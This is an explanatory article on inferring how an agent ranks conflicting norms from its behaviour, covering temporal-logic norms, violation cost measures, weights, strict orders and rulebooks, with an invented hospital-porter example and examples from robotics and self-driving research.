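# Inferring the priorities among norms from behaviour by assuming a minimum-violation planner

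## Norm conflicts and what behaviour can show about priorities

Inferring priorities among norms means working out how a person or machine ranks rules of conduct. The evidence is which rules it keeps and which it breaks when it cannot keep them all. This matters in robotics and machine ethics, where a designer can often list the rules a machine ought to follow but has no obvious way to decide how much weight to give each one. People settle such questions every day without putting numbers on them, so their behaviour is a natural source of evidence.

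In one family of methods, the researcher writes each norm as a formula in temporal logic, a logic for statements about how things unfold over time. The researcher then assumes that the observed person chose the course of action that broke the norms least, with breaches of important norms counting for more. If that is right, a decision to break one norm rather than another is evidence about which weighs more, and the researcher can use a record of such decisions to infer weights or a ranking.

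### Norms and norm conflicts

In ordinary use, a norm is a guideline for conduct. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the examples of traffic laws (a legal norm), queuing (a social norm) and fairness in automated decisions (an ethical norm). Some definitions also include enforcement. *NormGym* (2026), which simulates a community where a newcomer has to work out a hidden rule, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that others can see.

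The methods here treat a norm as a rule of conduct written as a temporal-logic formula, which a course of action either satisfies or violates. They ignore who enforces the rule and why anyone accepts it. They also ignore that people can fulfil moral norms to different degrees, as Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) point out in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*. Their example is kindness to children, which ranges from helping a child who has fallen in the street to finding homes for hundreds of refugee families. Scoring how badly someone violates a norm restores some of this gradation, but only for violations.

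Norms conflict easily. In another example from Arnold and colleagues, opening a fire hydrant to cool the neighbourhood children in a heat wave may break emergency limits on water use in a drought. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, start from a definition in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, under which φ and ψ conflict when both are obligatory but cannot both be true. In standard deontic logic, one such conflict has the absurd consequence that everything becomes obligatory. They avoid this by asking what is the best the agent can do in the situation, rather than what follows from the conflicting obligations.

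The rest of the discussion therefore uses a slightly wider definition, in which a norm conflict is a situation where no available course of action satisfies every norm. The following example shows how this differs from the two-norm version.

### A hospital porter with three norms

A hospital porter takes patients from a ward to the X-ray department. The porter has three norms: never pass through the private ward (P), never cross a wet floor (W), and never be overdue (D). Each time step in which the porter breaks a norm counts as one violation of that norm. Three routes lead to X-ray, and the building has three possible layouts that differ only in the length of the detour. The example and its journeys are invented.

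| Route | Layout 1: violations (P, W, D) | Layout 1: journeys | Layout 2: violations (P, W, D) | Layout 2: journeys | Layout 3: violations (P, W, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | (2, 0, 0) |
| Wet | (0, 3, 0) | 3 | (0, 3, 0) | 1 | (0, 3, 0) |
| Detour | (0, 0, 4) | 7 | (0, 0, 2) | 9 | (0, 0, 8) |

An observer has watched the porter make ten journeys in layout 1 and ten in layout 2. Nobody has watched the porter in layout 3, so journeys there can be used later to test predictions based on the inferred priorities.

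Any two of the porter's norms are compatible. The detour keeps P and W, the wet route keeps P and D, and the private ward keeps W and D. A search for conflicting pairs would therefore find none, even though every route breaks one norm. The observer can learn something about the porter's priorities from which norm the porter breaks.

### Environments and trajectories

The researcher needs a model of the environment to say which courses of action are available. The usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each state, a starting state, and a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. For the porter, a state would combine a place in the building with the time on the clock, and an action would be a choice of door. MDPs normally include a reward for each step, but Kasenberg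 and Scheutz leave it out because they use the norms to evaluate behaviour. They also add a labelling function, which lists the basic facts that hold in each state, such as "the floor here is wet".

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and the demonstrator is the person or machine whose trajectories the observer sees. A policy is a rule that gives the demonstrator's next action, or the probability of each possible action, based on what has happened so far. In the porter's building, the outcome of every action is certain, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a route. When chance plays a part, one policy can produce many trajectories, and even a careful demonstrator may violate a norm through bad luck.

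### Writing norms in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) joins the basic facts in the labels with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and adds operators for time. Four of these time operators are enough for most norms.

| Operator | Meaning | An everyday norm | As a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later step | Never smoke on the ward | G ¬smoking |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later step | Return the library book | F returned |
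| X φ (next) | φ holds at the next step | Whoever opens the gate shuts it at the next step | G (open → X shut) |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every step before that | Keep your seat belt on until the aircraft has stopped | belted U stopped |

The porter's three norms all have the form "always not …": G ¬private, G ¬wet and G ¬overdue. An observer can see a violation of such a norm as soon as it happens. A violation of "return the library book" is harder to identify because the norm sets no deadline, and the borrower may still bring the book back however long it has been missing. Standard LTL applies to sequences that never end, but researchers can use a version for finite sequences to describe journeys that end. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) uses such a version for the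 rules of the road.

A computer checks a trajectory against a formula using an automaton, a device with a finite number of internal states. The automaton reads the trajectory's labels one time step at a time, and its current internal state and the label it reads determine its next internal state. The gate norm needs only three internal states: nothing is due, the gate is due to be shut, and the norm is broken. Reading "open" moves the automaton from the first to the second. If the next label includes "shut", it returns to the first; otherwise it moves to the third and stays there. The verdict depends on the final internal state if the trajectory is finite, and on which internal states keep recurring if it is endless. The deterministic Rabin automata that Kasenberg and Scheutz use accept a trajectory if certain internal states occur only finitely often and certain others infinitely often.

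The automaton's internal state records whatever in the past still matters to the norm, and Arnold and colleagues show why this memory has to be supplied. In their example, an agent moves among three states and always passes through the middle one on its way between the other two. One norm requires an agent coming from the first state to go on to the third, and the other forbids an agent coming from the third state to go straight back there. The right action in the middle state therefore alternates. An observer cannot single out this behaviour with a reward on single steps, because for any such reward, some optimal policy always takes the same action in the middle state and so breaks one of the two norms. Pairing each state of the world with the current state of the automaton solves the problem, because the middle state then splits into two, one for each direction of travel.

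### The inverse problem and its assumption

The forward problem is to plan the course of action with the least violation, given the environment, the norms and the priorities among them. In the inverse problem, an observer who knows the environment and the norms sees trajectories and infers which priorities would have led to them.

Priorities can take the form of weights, where a weight is the price of one unit of violation, or of a strict order, in which no amount of lower-ranked violation outweighs any higher-ranked violation. With weights, a route's cost is the sum of its violations, each multiplied by the weight of the norm it breaks. The assumption behind the whole approach is that the demonstrator picks the trajectory for which this prioritised violation is smallest. Suppose the porter in layout 1 takes the wet route once. Under the assumption, three wet steps cost the porter no more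 than two steps in the private ward, and no more than four overdue steps:

3w_W ≤ 2w_P and 3w_W ≤ 4w_D.

The journey supports only a comparison between the particular amounts of delay and wet floor involved. It does not show that punctuality matters more to the porter than dry floors, because the porter might have chosen differently if the delay had been shorter.

The assumption requires the porter to know the three norms and the building, compare all the routes, and have no other aim that competes with the norms, such as visiting a friend on the way. Having a destination is compatible with the assumption. In the planner of Reyes Castro and colleagues, the vehicle must first reach its goal, then break the rules as little as possible, and only then save time among routes that are equal on the first two counts.

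Taken literally, the assumption fails for the porter. A perfect minimiser with fixed weights would sometimes take the wet route and sometimes the detour in layout 1 only if their total weighted violations were exactly equal. In layout 2 the detour involves half as much delay, so its total would then be lower and the porter should never take the wet route there, but the record includes one such journey. A strict order also fails, because it allows no mixing of routes in either layout. Any workable version of the assumption has to let the demonstrator occasionally choose the worse route.

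An assumption of this kind is needed because behaviour on its own implies nothing about priorities. Two other porters could make the same twenty journeys as the porter who tries to do as little wrong as possible. One looks for the worst violation available, so for this porter every inequality above is reversed. The other has no view about norms and follows a coloured line on the floor, which the cleaners sometimes move.

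Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as whatever converts a person's reward function into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses the planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. The proof doesn't depend on any property of reward functions, so it also holds for priorities among norms. More observations of behaviour would not identify the person's priorities, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows how the person acts in every state.

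Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as with the contrarian porter, gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible one, and some plainly absurd explanations are simpler still. If a machine is supposed to act on the person's behalf, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible. Choosing among the explanations therefore requires assumptions from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people often agree when they judge one another irrational, which suggests that people already share assumptions of this kind. The minimum-violation assumption is one candidate, and any priorities inferred using it are conditional on it.

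The best-known related problem is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In reinforcement learning, a machine learns to act so as to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. IRL starts from behaviour and infers the reward that the behaviour presumably pursues. Ng and Russell stated the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and noted that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL to revealed preference in economics. They stress that every IRL method needs a behavioural model, an account of how preferences lead to actions, and that the usual models are far simpler than people are. Inferring the priorities among known norms is a narrower task than general IRL, since the norms fix what counts as a violation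 and only their weights or order remain unknown. Some ambiguity remains, because doubling all three of the porter's weights, for instance, changes none of the porter's choices.

Successful inference from behaviour recovers the ranking of norms that the demonstrator acts on, but it does not show whether anyone ought to share that ranking. IRL has the same limitation. Arnold and colleagues describe a simulated shopper who can buy a trinket for 30 dollars or steal it. The trinket is worth 60 to the shopper, and getting caught means a loss of 100. Stealing is therefore the better choice for the shopper whenever the chance of getting caught is below about 30 per cent, and an observer who learns from this shopper learns to steal.

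### A short history

Work on the forward problem came first. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) considered a self-driving car that leaves its lane to get past a parked car, because avoiding a collision matters more than staying in lane. Earlier planners looked for a plan that met the whole specification and reported failure if none existed. Their planner assigns a reward to each LTL formula and finds the plan with the largest total reward. They tried it on a rescue mission with three captured units, where picking up a unit and bringing it to base earned 10 and keeping a vehicle safe earned 1. The plan sacrificed one vehicle and brought back two units. In the same year, Reyes Castro and colleagues extended the approach to vehicles in continuous motion. They measured a violation by how much of the trajectory one would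 have to erase for the rest to obey the rule.

Both of these planners were designed for actions with deterministic outcomes. Kasenberg and Scheutz extended the approach to Markov decision processes (MDPs), where outcomes can be random, and applied it to social and moral norms instead of the rules of the road. They tested it on a vacuum-cleaning robot with weights of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for not letting a human come to harm. When there is broken glass and no way to warn anyone, the robot vacuums up the glass even though this damages it. They chose the weights by hand, and they acknowledge that the method needs both the formulas and the weights in advance.

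The step from planning to inference began with *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), which searches for the norm itself, in the form of an LTL formula that explains the behaviour of demonstrators that minimise violation. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) addresses the problem of finding weights for given norms from observed behaviour. Its method and results are not reported here. More recent work uses logics over continuous quantities. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) learns the weights inside a formula from comparisons, rankings or demonstrations, while guaranteeing that the result stays safe. Its method was tested on robot navigation and on data from Formula 1 racing.

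## Measuring how badly a trajectory violates a norm

Before weighing one norm against another, the researcher has to decide how to measure how much each trajectory violates each norm. The table of the porter's routes does this by counting time steps, so three steps on a wet floor count three times as much as one. Another porter might think of the whole crossing as one violation, or care about how wet the floor was.

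The usual measure is a violation cost, which is zero if the trajectory satisfies the norm and grows as the violation gets worse. An observer who chooses a particular cost assumes that the demonstrator was trying to keep that quantity small. The choice affects the inferred priorities because behaviour depends only on each norm's weight multiplied by the amount of violation. If the observer's measure gives half the amount that the demonstrator had in mind, the inferred weight of that norm will be twice the demonstrator's.

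### All or nothing

The simplest measure is 1 if a trajectory violates the norm at all and 0 otherwise. The planner of Tůmová and colleagues works this way. A trajectory earns a formula's reward only if it satisfies the whole formula, so a single violation loses as much reward as a thousand violations.

A demonstrator who thinks like this has no reason to limit further violations of a norm after the first. For example, such a porter who has put one foot on the wet floor has no reason to get off it quickly. Some norms do work this way, since a secret can be revealed to the same person only once, and a vehicle in the rescue mission can be lost only once.

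The measure works poorly for standing duties. Kasenberg and Scheutz, in their 2017 work on inferring formulas, call it the obvious choice but reject it because, for "always p", it cannot distinguish a trajectory where p almost always holds from one where p never holds. In their vacuum-cleaning example, a person keeps making new messes, so no policy keeps the rooms clean at every step, and a robot that cleans all day scores the same as one that does nothing. An observer using this measure could learn nothing from the robot's cleaning about how much weight the cleanliness norm has.

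The porter's three layouts would also look identical, since every route in them breaks exactly one norm. The observer would have to attribute any change in the porter's choices between layouts to chance.

### Counting skipped steps

Kasenberg and Scheutz instead ask how much of the trajectory one would have to leave out for the rest to satisfy the norm. Let N be a set of time steps, and let τ∖N be the trajectory τ without those steps. The violation cost of τ for a norm φ is

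Viol_φ(τ) = min Σ_{t∈N} γ^t, taken over all sets N for which τ∖N satisfies φ.

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps cheaper to skip.

If p fails only at steps 2 and 5 of a trajectory, satisfying the norm "always p" requires skipping both steps, so the set N of skipped steps must contain 2 and 5. Skipping any other step would add to the total without removing a failure, so N = {2, 5} gives the smallest total. That total is γ² + γ⁵, which is about 1.93 if γ is 0.99. Without discounting it would be 2, the number of steps at which p fails.

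For norms that connect one step to another, the measured violation depends on how the researcher words the formula. Take the gate norm, G (open → X shut), where "open" marks the act of opening. Suppose a walker opens the gate at step 3 and shuts it at step 5, one step late. Skipping step 4 brings the opening and the shutting together, which gives a violation of γ⁴. If the walker leaves the gate open for an hour, the smallest repair is to skip step 3, the opening itself. That gives a violation of γ³, practically the same as for the one-step delay. If the walker minds how long the gate stands open, the researcher needs a different formula, such as "the gate is never standing open", which counts every step when the gate is open.

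Skipping steps cannot repair an "eventually" norm that the demonstrator never meets. If the borrower never returns the library book, removing steps from the trajectory cannot add the return. No set N qualifies, so the minimum does not exist. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore give a fixed penalty of 1/(1 − γ) to any situation from which the norm can no longer be met. This equals the penalty for skipping every step from then on, which is 100 if γ is 0.99.

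The figure of 100 depends on γ, not on the norm. If a demonstrator permanently gives up an "eventually" norm to avoid a single immediate breach of another norm, the observer concludes that the second norm weighs at least 100 times as much as the first. With γ at 0.9, the same behaviour would imply a factor of only 10.

Real records also end before it is clear whether some norms will be satisfied. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the demonstrator acts at random after the last observed step, and they add the violation expected from those random actions. They concede that this assumption is probably wrong, but assuming that the demonstrator kept trying to satisfy the norm would artificially lower the measured violation. Because outcomes can also depend on luck, they define a second version of the cost that uses the actions the demonstrator chose as well as the states that followed.

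### Discounting later violations

Discounting keeps the weighted sum of violations finite when a trajectory and its violations never end. It also makes later violations count for less. If γ is 0.99, a violation 69 steps from now counts half as much as the same violation now. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call this weighting debatable in their work on norm conflicts.

One of their own scenarios shows how much can depend on γ. The vacuum-cleaning robot finds broken glass again, but this time it can warn the person, who may be on the phone. Interrupting someone breaks a norm of weight 5. The robot takes one step to reach the person, who is still talking with probability 0.8. If the robot gives the warning and then leaves the glass on the floor forever, the expected cost is

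5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96.

Vacuuming up the glass damages the robot and has a violation score of 200, so the robot gives the warning and leaves the glass. If γ rises to 0.999 and every weight stays the same, the score for a permanently dirty room rises from 100 to 1,000. Giving the warning and leaving the glass then scores about 1,004, so vacuuming has the lower score.

The same sensitivity affects inference. Suppose an observer knows the robot's weights for cleaning and interrupting, sees it leave the glass, and wants to infer its weight for damage to itself. The observer will conclude that this weight is at least 104 if γ is 0.99, and at least 1,004 if γ is 0.999.

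Kasenberg and Scheutz discuss two alternatives. One is a finite horizon, where the planner adds up violations only until some last step. They object that this is similarly short-sighted, since a breach just after the horizon isn't counted. The other is the long-run average, the violation per time step as the number of steps grows without limit. Temporary violations then have no effect. A porter who walked through the private ward every day for a year, and never again in an endless career, would have an average of zero. They suggest that some hybrid might work better, but leave it to future work.

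Many demonstrations avoid the problem because they have a natural end. The porter's journeys end at a natural point, so the observer can count every step equally, as in the table of routes.

### Level of unsafety

The erasure measure that Reyes Castro and colleagues use for driving is also undiscounted. Its value, the "level of unsafety", is the rule's priority multiplied by the smallest amount of the trajectory that one must erase to satisfy the rule. For a car in continuous motion, this amount is the duration of the erased stretches instead of the number of steps.

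Tůmová's doctoral thesis, *Quantitative Formal Methods for High-level Robot Path Planning* (2013), contains a small example in which a robot passes through regions A, D, C, E, C and B in that order. The rule "never enter C" has priority 1, and obeying it would mean erasing both visits to C, so the level of unsafety is 2. The rule "visit D only after E" has priority 3, and erasing the visit to D is enough to obey it, so the level is 3.

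To compute the level of unsafety, one can add transitions to the automaton that checks the rule. These let the automaton read any label in any internal state and stay in that state, which has the same effect as erasing the step. Each added transition has a weight equal to the rule's priority. Tůmová proves by induction that the lowest total weight of any accepted run through this automaton is exactly the level of unsafety. Kasenberg and Scheutz use the same device when their planner chooses at each step whether to keep or suspend a norm. An empty trajectory obeys every safety rule by convention, so erasing every step is always a possible repair and no artificial maximum is necessary.

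Time is the wrong unit for some rules, so Reyes Castro and colleagues make an exception for crossing the centre line and penalise each crossing once, however long it takes. In one simulation, a car has to pass two obstacles. With rules only against using the pavement and driving in the wrong direction, it returns to its own lane between the obstacles, and its level of unsafety is 46.4. When they add a penalty of 10 for crossing a dotted line, the same path scores 87.4. Staying in the wrong lane between the obstacles scores 84.1, so the car does that instead.

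The second car stays in the wrong lane longer than it has to because it is avoiding extra crossings. Its weight for the rule against driving in the wrong direction is unchanged, but an observer who measured only the time in the wrong lane would infer that the weight was low.

### Size, duration or both

The measures so far register that a step breaks a norm but not by how much. Signal temporal logic (STL) can supply this, because its formulas are about real-valued quantities such as speed and distance. Each formula has a robustness, η. A positive η is the margin by which a trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative η is the amount by which it falls short. For "speed at most 50", the robustness at each step is 50 minus the speed. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of the two values it joins. The violation cost is the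 negative part:

c = −min(0, η).

This gives a sensible cost to some "eventually" norms that skipping cannot repair. If a delivery robot must come within 1 metre of a door at some point but never gets closer than 4 metres, the cost is 3.

The standard robustness of an "always" norm depends only on the worst moment, so it ignores how long a violation lasts. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of two cars that swerve equally far out of their lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. One returns to its lane and the other never does, yet both have the same robustness for "stay in lane". A measure of duration alone ignores how severe the violation is, so a wheel over the line counts the same as a car on the wrong side of the road for the same length of time.

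They list many attempts to combine the size and duration of a violation, and add their own, space-left-time robustness. This measure starts at a moment of violation and covers the unbroken stretch of violation that follows. For each step in that stretch, it adds the size of the violation to w × (steps elapsed ÷ length of the planning period), and its value is the largest of these sums. Increasing w shifts the planner's priority from reducing the size of violations to shortening them.

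The worst trajectory can be different under each measure. In an invented example, three drivers each have a speed limit of 50 km/h for 20 time steps. One drives at 70 for a single step, another at 52 for ten steps in a row, and the third at 52 on ten separate steps. The example sets w so that each further step in an unbroken stretch adds 1.

| Violation cost | One step at 70 | Ten steps in a row at 52 | Ten separate steps at 52 |
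|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps skipped, no discounting | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Number of occasions | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Largest excess (standard robustness) | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Average excess over all 20 steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size and duration together (space-left-time) | 20 | 11 | 2 |

Someone who wants to keep the largest excess small will prefer ten steps at 52 to one step at 70, while someone who wants the fewest steps in violation will prefer the one step at 70. The average excess takes both size and duration into account, but it treats both cases as equally bad.

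Halder and colleagues compared the measures on 21 hand-drawn paths around a broken-down vehicle, at two points in the manoeuvre. At the later point, standard robustness gave the same value to all eleven paths that turned back towards the lane. A pure time measure could separate only the three paths that brought the car completely back into its lane. Their own measure and two that use averages distinguished the paths well at both points. In a simulated junction with an ambulance coming from behind, the car moved aside and then returned to its lane with most measures, but with the pure time measure it drove off the road and did not come back. The rules and their ranking were the same in every run, so a difference in behaviour need not reflect a difference in priorities.

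Planning took between about 355 and 384 milliseconds on average with every measure, so computing time is little reason to choose a worse one. A different problem with averaging is that it can understate the violation of a norm with several parts. Halder and colleagues describe a norm "A and B" in which A fails by 100 and B holds by only 0.1. The violation is 50 under one averaging measure. If the demonstrator actually minds the full 100, the observer will infer twice the true weight.

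With a combined measure, the observer also has to guess the demonstrator's w or estimate it along with the weights, whereas a planner's designer can choose w. Concern also need not grow in proportion to the excess. Halder and colleagues remark that 0.5 and 1 km/h over the limit may be practically equivalent while 10 km/h over is far more serious, and their planner sorts violations into bands partly for this reason.

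### Choosing a measure

A reasonable starting point is to ask what makes a longer or larger breach of the norm worse, if anything does.

| Kind of norm | Example | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| A breach is final | Do not reveal the diagnosis | All or nothing |
| Harm continues while the breach lasts | Do not block the fire exit | Time steps or seconds |
| Each breach is a separate act | Do not interrupt | Occasions |
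| The norm limits a quantity | Keep to the speed limit | Size, with duration if it matters |
| The norm sets a task | Return the library book | All or nothing, or lateness after an added deadline |

When a norm protects several people, the researcher also has to choose how to combine the violations towards each of them. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes the violation towards one road user at one moment, the violation towards that road user over the whole trajectory, and the total over all road users. At each stage the researcher can use a sum or an Lp norm, which raises each violation to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is a sum, and as p grows it approaches the largest violation. The choice determines whether passing too close to three pedestrians counts as three times as bad as passing too close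 to one.

The share of total time spent violating a norm can mislead when the norm applies only briefly. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) checks recorded traffic against formal rules and finds that drivers in its German data fail to keep a safe distance about 8 per cent of the time. That figure is informative because the rule always applies. The paper's rule for safe lane changes applies only at the instant of the change, so dividing by total time gives a share near zero. The paper's preferred measure divides by the time during which the rule applied.

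*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) acknowledges the same effect in its own compliance score. If a rule applies at 10 steps out of 1,000 and the driver breaks it at all 10, the score is still 99 out of 100. The score works for the paper's purpose, which is to compare two planners in the same scenario, because the rule applies about equally often to both. But it would be badly misleading as evidence of priorities, because the driver would appear to respect most the norms that seldom apply.

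The porter shows what happens to the weights when the observer counts time steps and the demonstrator counts occasions. Suppose a porter thinks that one crossing of a wet floor, one trip through the private ward and one late arrival are equally bad. This porter has no preference among the three routes in any layout. An observer who counts steps interprets that indifference as follows:

- Layout 1: 2w_P = 3w_W = 4w_D, so a step in the private ward weighs twice as much as a step of delay.
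- Layout 2: 2w_P = 3w_W = 2w_D, so the two weigh the same.
- Layout 3: 2w_P = 3w_W = 8w_D, so the private ward weighs four times as much.

The porter's priorities are the same throughout, but the inferred ratio changes with the length of the detour. When inferred weights shift like this between environments, the measure may be wrong. An observer with data from only one layout would not see the shift.

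The porter in the original record took the detour more often in layout 2, where the delay was shorter. A porter who counts steps would be expected to change in this direction, while one who counts occasions would have no reason to change. But with only ten journeys in each layout, the difference could easily be chance.

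## Combining the norms: weights, strict orders and partial orders

Once the researcher has chosen a violation cost for each norm, every course of action has a list of costs, such as (0, 0, 4) for the porter's detour in layout 1. One route dominates another if its cost is lower for at least one norm and higher for none, which makes it better whatever the priorities are. None of the porter's routes dominates another, so the best route depends on how violations of different norms trade off. An observer has to assume some form of trade-off before estimating any priorities.

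### Weighted sums

Written as a formula, the weighted sum of violations for a trajectory τ is

C(τ) = w₁c₁(τ) + w₂c₂(τ) + … + wₙcₙ(τ),

where cᵢ(τ) is the violation cost of τ for norm i and wᵢ is that norm's positive weight. The ratio of two weights works like an exchange rate. If w_W/w_D is 2, the porter will accept up to two overdue steps to avoid one wet step. The rate stays the same however late the porter already is, so the hundredth overdue step is exactly as bad as the first.

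### Strict orders

With a strict order, the demonstrator compares trajectories on the highest-ranked norm first and considers the next norm only if they tie. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words in the same way, letter by letter.

Exact ties are rare when violations are continuous, so under a strict order a tiny difference on the higher-ranked norm can determine the choice. In an example from Halder and colleagues, where the first norm ranks above the second, one option has violations of 3.005 and 100, and the other has 3.006 and 2. The strict order selects the first option because it is better by 0.001 on the first norm. Many people would choose the second option, and an observer who assumed a strict order would then wrongly conclude that they rank the second norm above the first.

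### Rulebooks

A strict order needs a ranking for every pair of norms. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed a looser structure for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook consists of a set of rules, each with its own violation measure, and a priority ranking that may be incomplete. One rule may outrank another, the two may have equal rank, or they may be left uncompared.

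Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does. If the rulebook ranks every rule above or below every other, this gives the strict order. If it ranks no rule above another, x is at least as good as y only when x violates no rule more than y does.

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that finds an obstacle in its lane. The car can stop, squeeze past inside the lane, or cross the lane boundary on a shorter or a longer path. The rule against getting stuck ranks highest and the rule in favour of short paths lowest. The rules on staying in lane and on keeping clear of obstacles are in between, with no order specified between them. So every way past the obstacle is better than stopping, and the shorter path across the boundary is better than the longer one, but squeezing past is neither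 better nor worse than crossing the boundary.

When a driver squeezes past, an observer who assumes a complete ranking can infer that the driver ranks staying in lane above clearance. If the ranking may be incomplete, the observer can infer only that the driver does not rank clearance above staying in lane.

The designer has to merge rules of equal rank into one rule, for instance by taking a weighted sum, before they can trade off against each other. A weighted sum gives a mixed scheme, with weights within each rank and a strict order between ranks. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggested a similar scheme for norms, with weights only for those that have the same priority or that the ranking does not compare, although the planner they built uses weights for all norms. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving systems, puts rules into groups. If the collision-avoidance group outranks the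 passenger-comfort group, every collision-avoidance rule outranks every passenger-comfort rule.

### What each scheme predicts for the porter

Suppose the observer assumes a strict order with W above D. Each of the porter's routes breaks only one norm, so the porter takes the route that breaks the lowest-ranked norm. W is not the lowest, so the porter never crosses the wet floor. If D ranks lowest, the porter takes the detour in all three layouts, and would do so even if it meant 800 overdue steps. If P ranks lowest, the porter always goes through the private ward, but none of the twenty recorded journeys does.

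If a rulebook's only ranking is W above D, it rules out the wet route and permits the other two. Adding P above D leaves only the detour, with no ranking between P and W needed. Nor can we infer such a ranking from a porter who always takes the detour, because the detour keeps both norms.

With weights, the choice can depend on the length of the detour. If we assume for now that the route through the private ward always has the highest weighted total, the porter compares 3w_W with 4w_D in layout 1, 2w_D in layout 2 and 8w_D in layout 3.

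| Assumption | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Layout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w_W/w_D below 2/3 | Wet | Wet | Wet |
| w_W/w_D between 2/3 and 4/3 | Wet | Detour | Wet |
| w_W/w_D between 4/3 and 8/3 | Detour | Detour | Wet |
| w_W/w_D above 8/3 | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Strict order with D lowest | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Strict order with W lowest | Wet | Wet | Wet |

The porter took the detour on most journeys in layouts 1 and 2. This fits any ratio above 4/3, and also the strict order with D lowest, if the four journeys across the wet floor were slips. Journeys in layout 3 could help decide between them. If the porter usually took the wet route there, no strict order would fit. If the porter kept taking the detour, the strict order and a ratio above 8/3 would fit equally well.

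Weights cannot fit every pattern of choices. No ratio of weights leads to the detour in layout 1 and the wet route in layout 2, because the detour is shorter in layout 2, which can only make it more attractive.

The assumption about the private ward also matters. With w_P = 2.5, w_W = 2 and w_D = 1, the detour has the lowest penalty in layouts 1 and 2. In layout 3, the penalties are 5 for the private ward, 6 for the wet route and 8 for the detour, so the porter would use the private ward. The four journeys across the wet floor make these weights less plausible, since the private ward would have had a lower penalty each time.

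### When weights can imitate a strict order

In the porter's building, a ratio above 8/3 leads to the same behaviour as the strict order with D lowest. In general, weights can give the same behaviour as a strict order if violations come in whole units and have an upper limit.

In the simplest case, each norm is either kept or broken. Tůmová and colleagues note that with n norms, numbered from the most important down, a reward of 2^(n−i) for keeping norm i produces the strict order. With four norms, the rewards are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each reward is larger than the sum of the later ones, so keeping a norm is always worth more than keeping every norm below it.

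If a trajectory can violate each norm up to M times, the weights have to be further apart. The hardest case is an option that avoids one violation of norm i but adds M violations of every lower-ranked norm. The weights therefore have to satisfy

wᵢ > M × (wᵢ₊₁ + … + wₙ).

Weights of (M + 1)^(n−i) always satisfy this. With three norms and at most eight violations of each, they are 81, 9 and 1. The porter's layouts need a ratio of only 8/3 between W and D because crossing the wet floor always takes three steps. With five norms and up to 100 violations of each, the highest weight rises to 101⁴, or about 104 million. The vacuum robot's weights of 1, 200 and 40,000 meet the condition for immediate violations if γ is 0.99, because discounting then limits the total violation of each norm to 100.

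If the number of overdue steps has no upper limit, no fixed weights can put W strictly above D, since a long enough delay will outweigh a wet step. A different kind of numerical score may still work. For *a* wet steps and *b* overdue steps, the score *a* + *b*/(*b* + 1) puts W strictly above D, because the second term never reaches 1.

When violations can take any real value, generally no numerical score can reproduce a strict order, as Halder and colleagues point out. The standard argument starts by assuming that such a score s exists for two norms. For each amount x of the higher-ranked violation, the score must rise as the lower-ranked violation goes from 0 to 1, so there is a gap between s(x, 0) and s(x, 1). The gaps for different values of x cannot overlap, because every outcome with a smaller x must score below every outcome with a larger x. Each gap contains a fraction, so every real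 number x would have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so the score cannot exist.

For any finite set of options, large enough weights reproduce a strict order of the norms, but they may fail when a new option appears. Weights that fit a demonstrator's choices among a few routes may therefore not predict the next choice.

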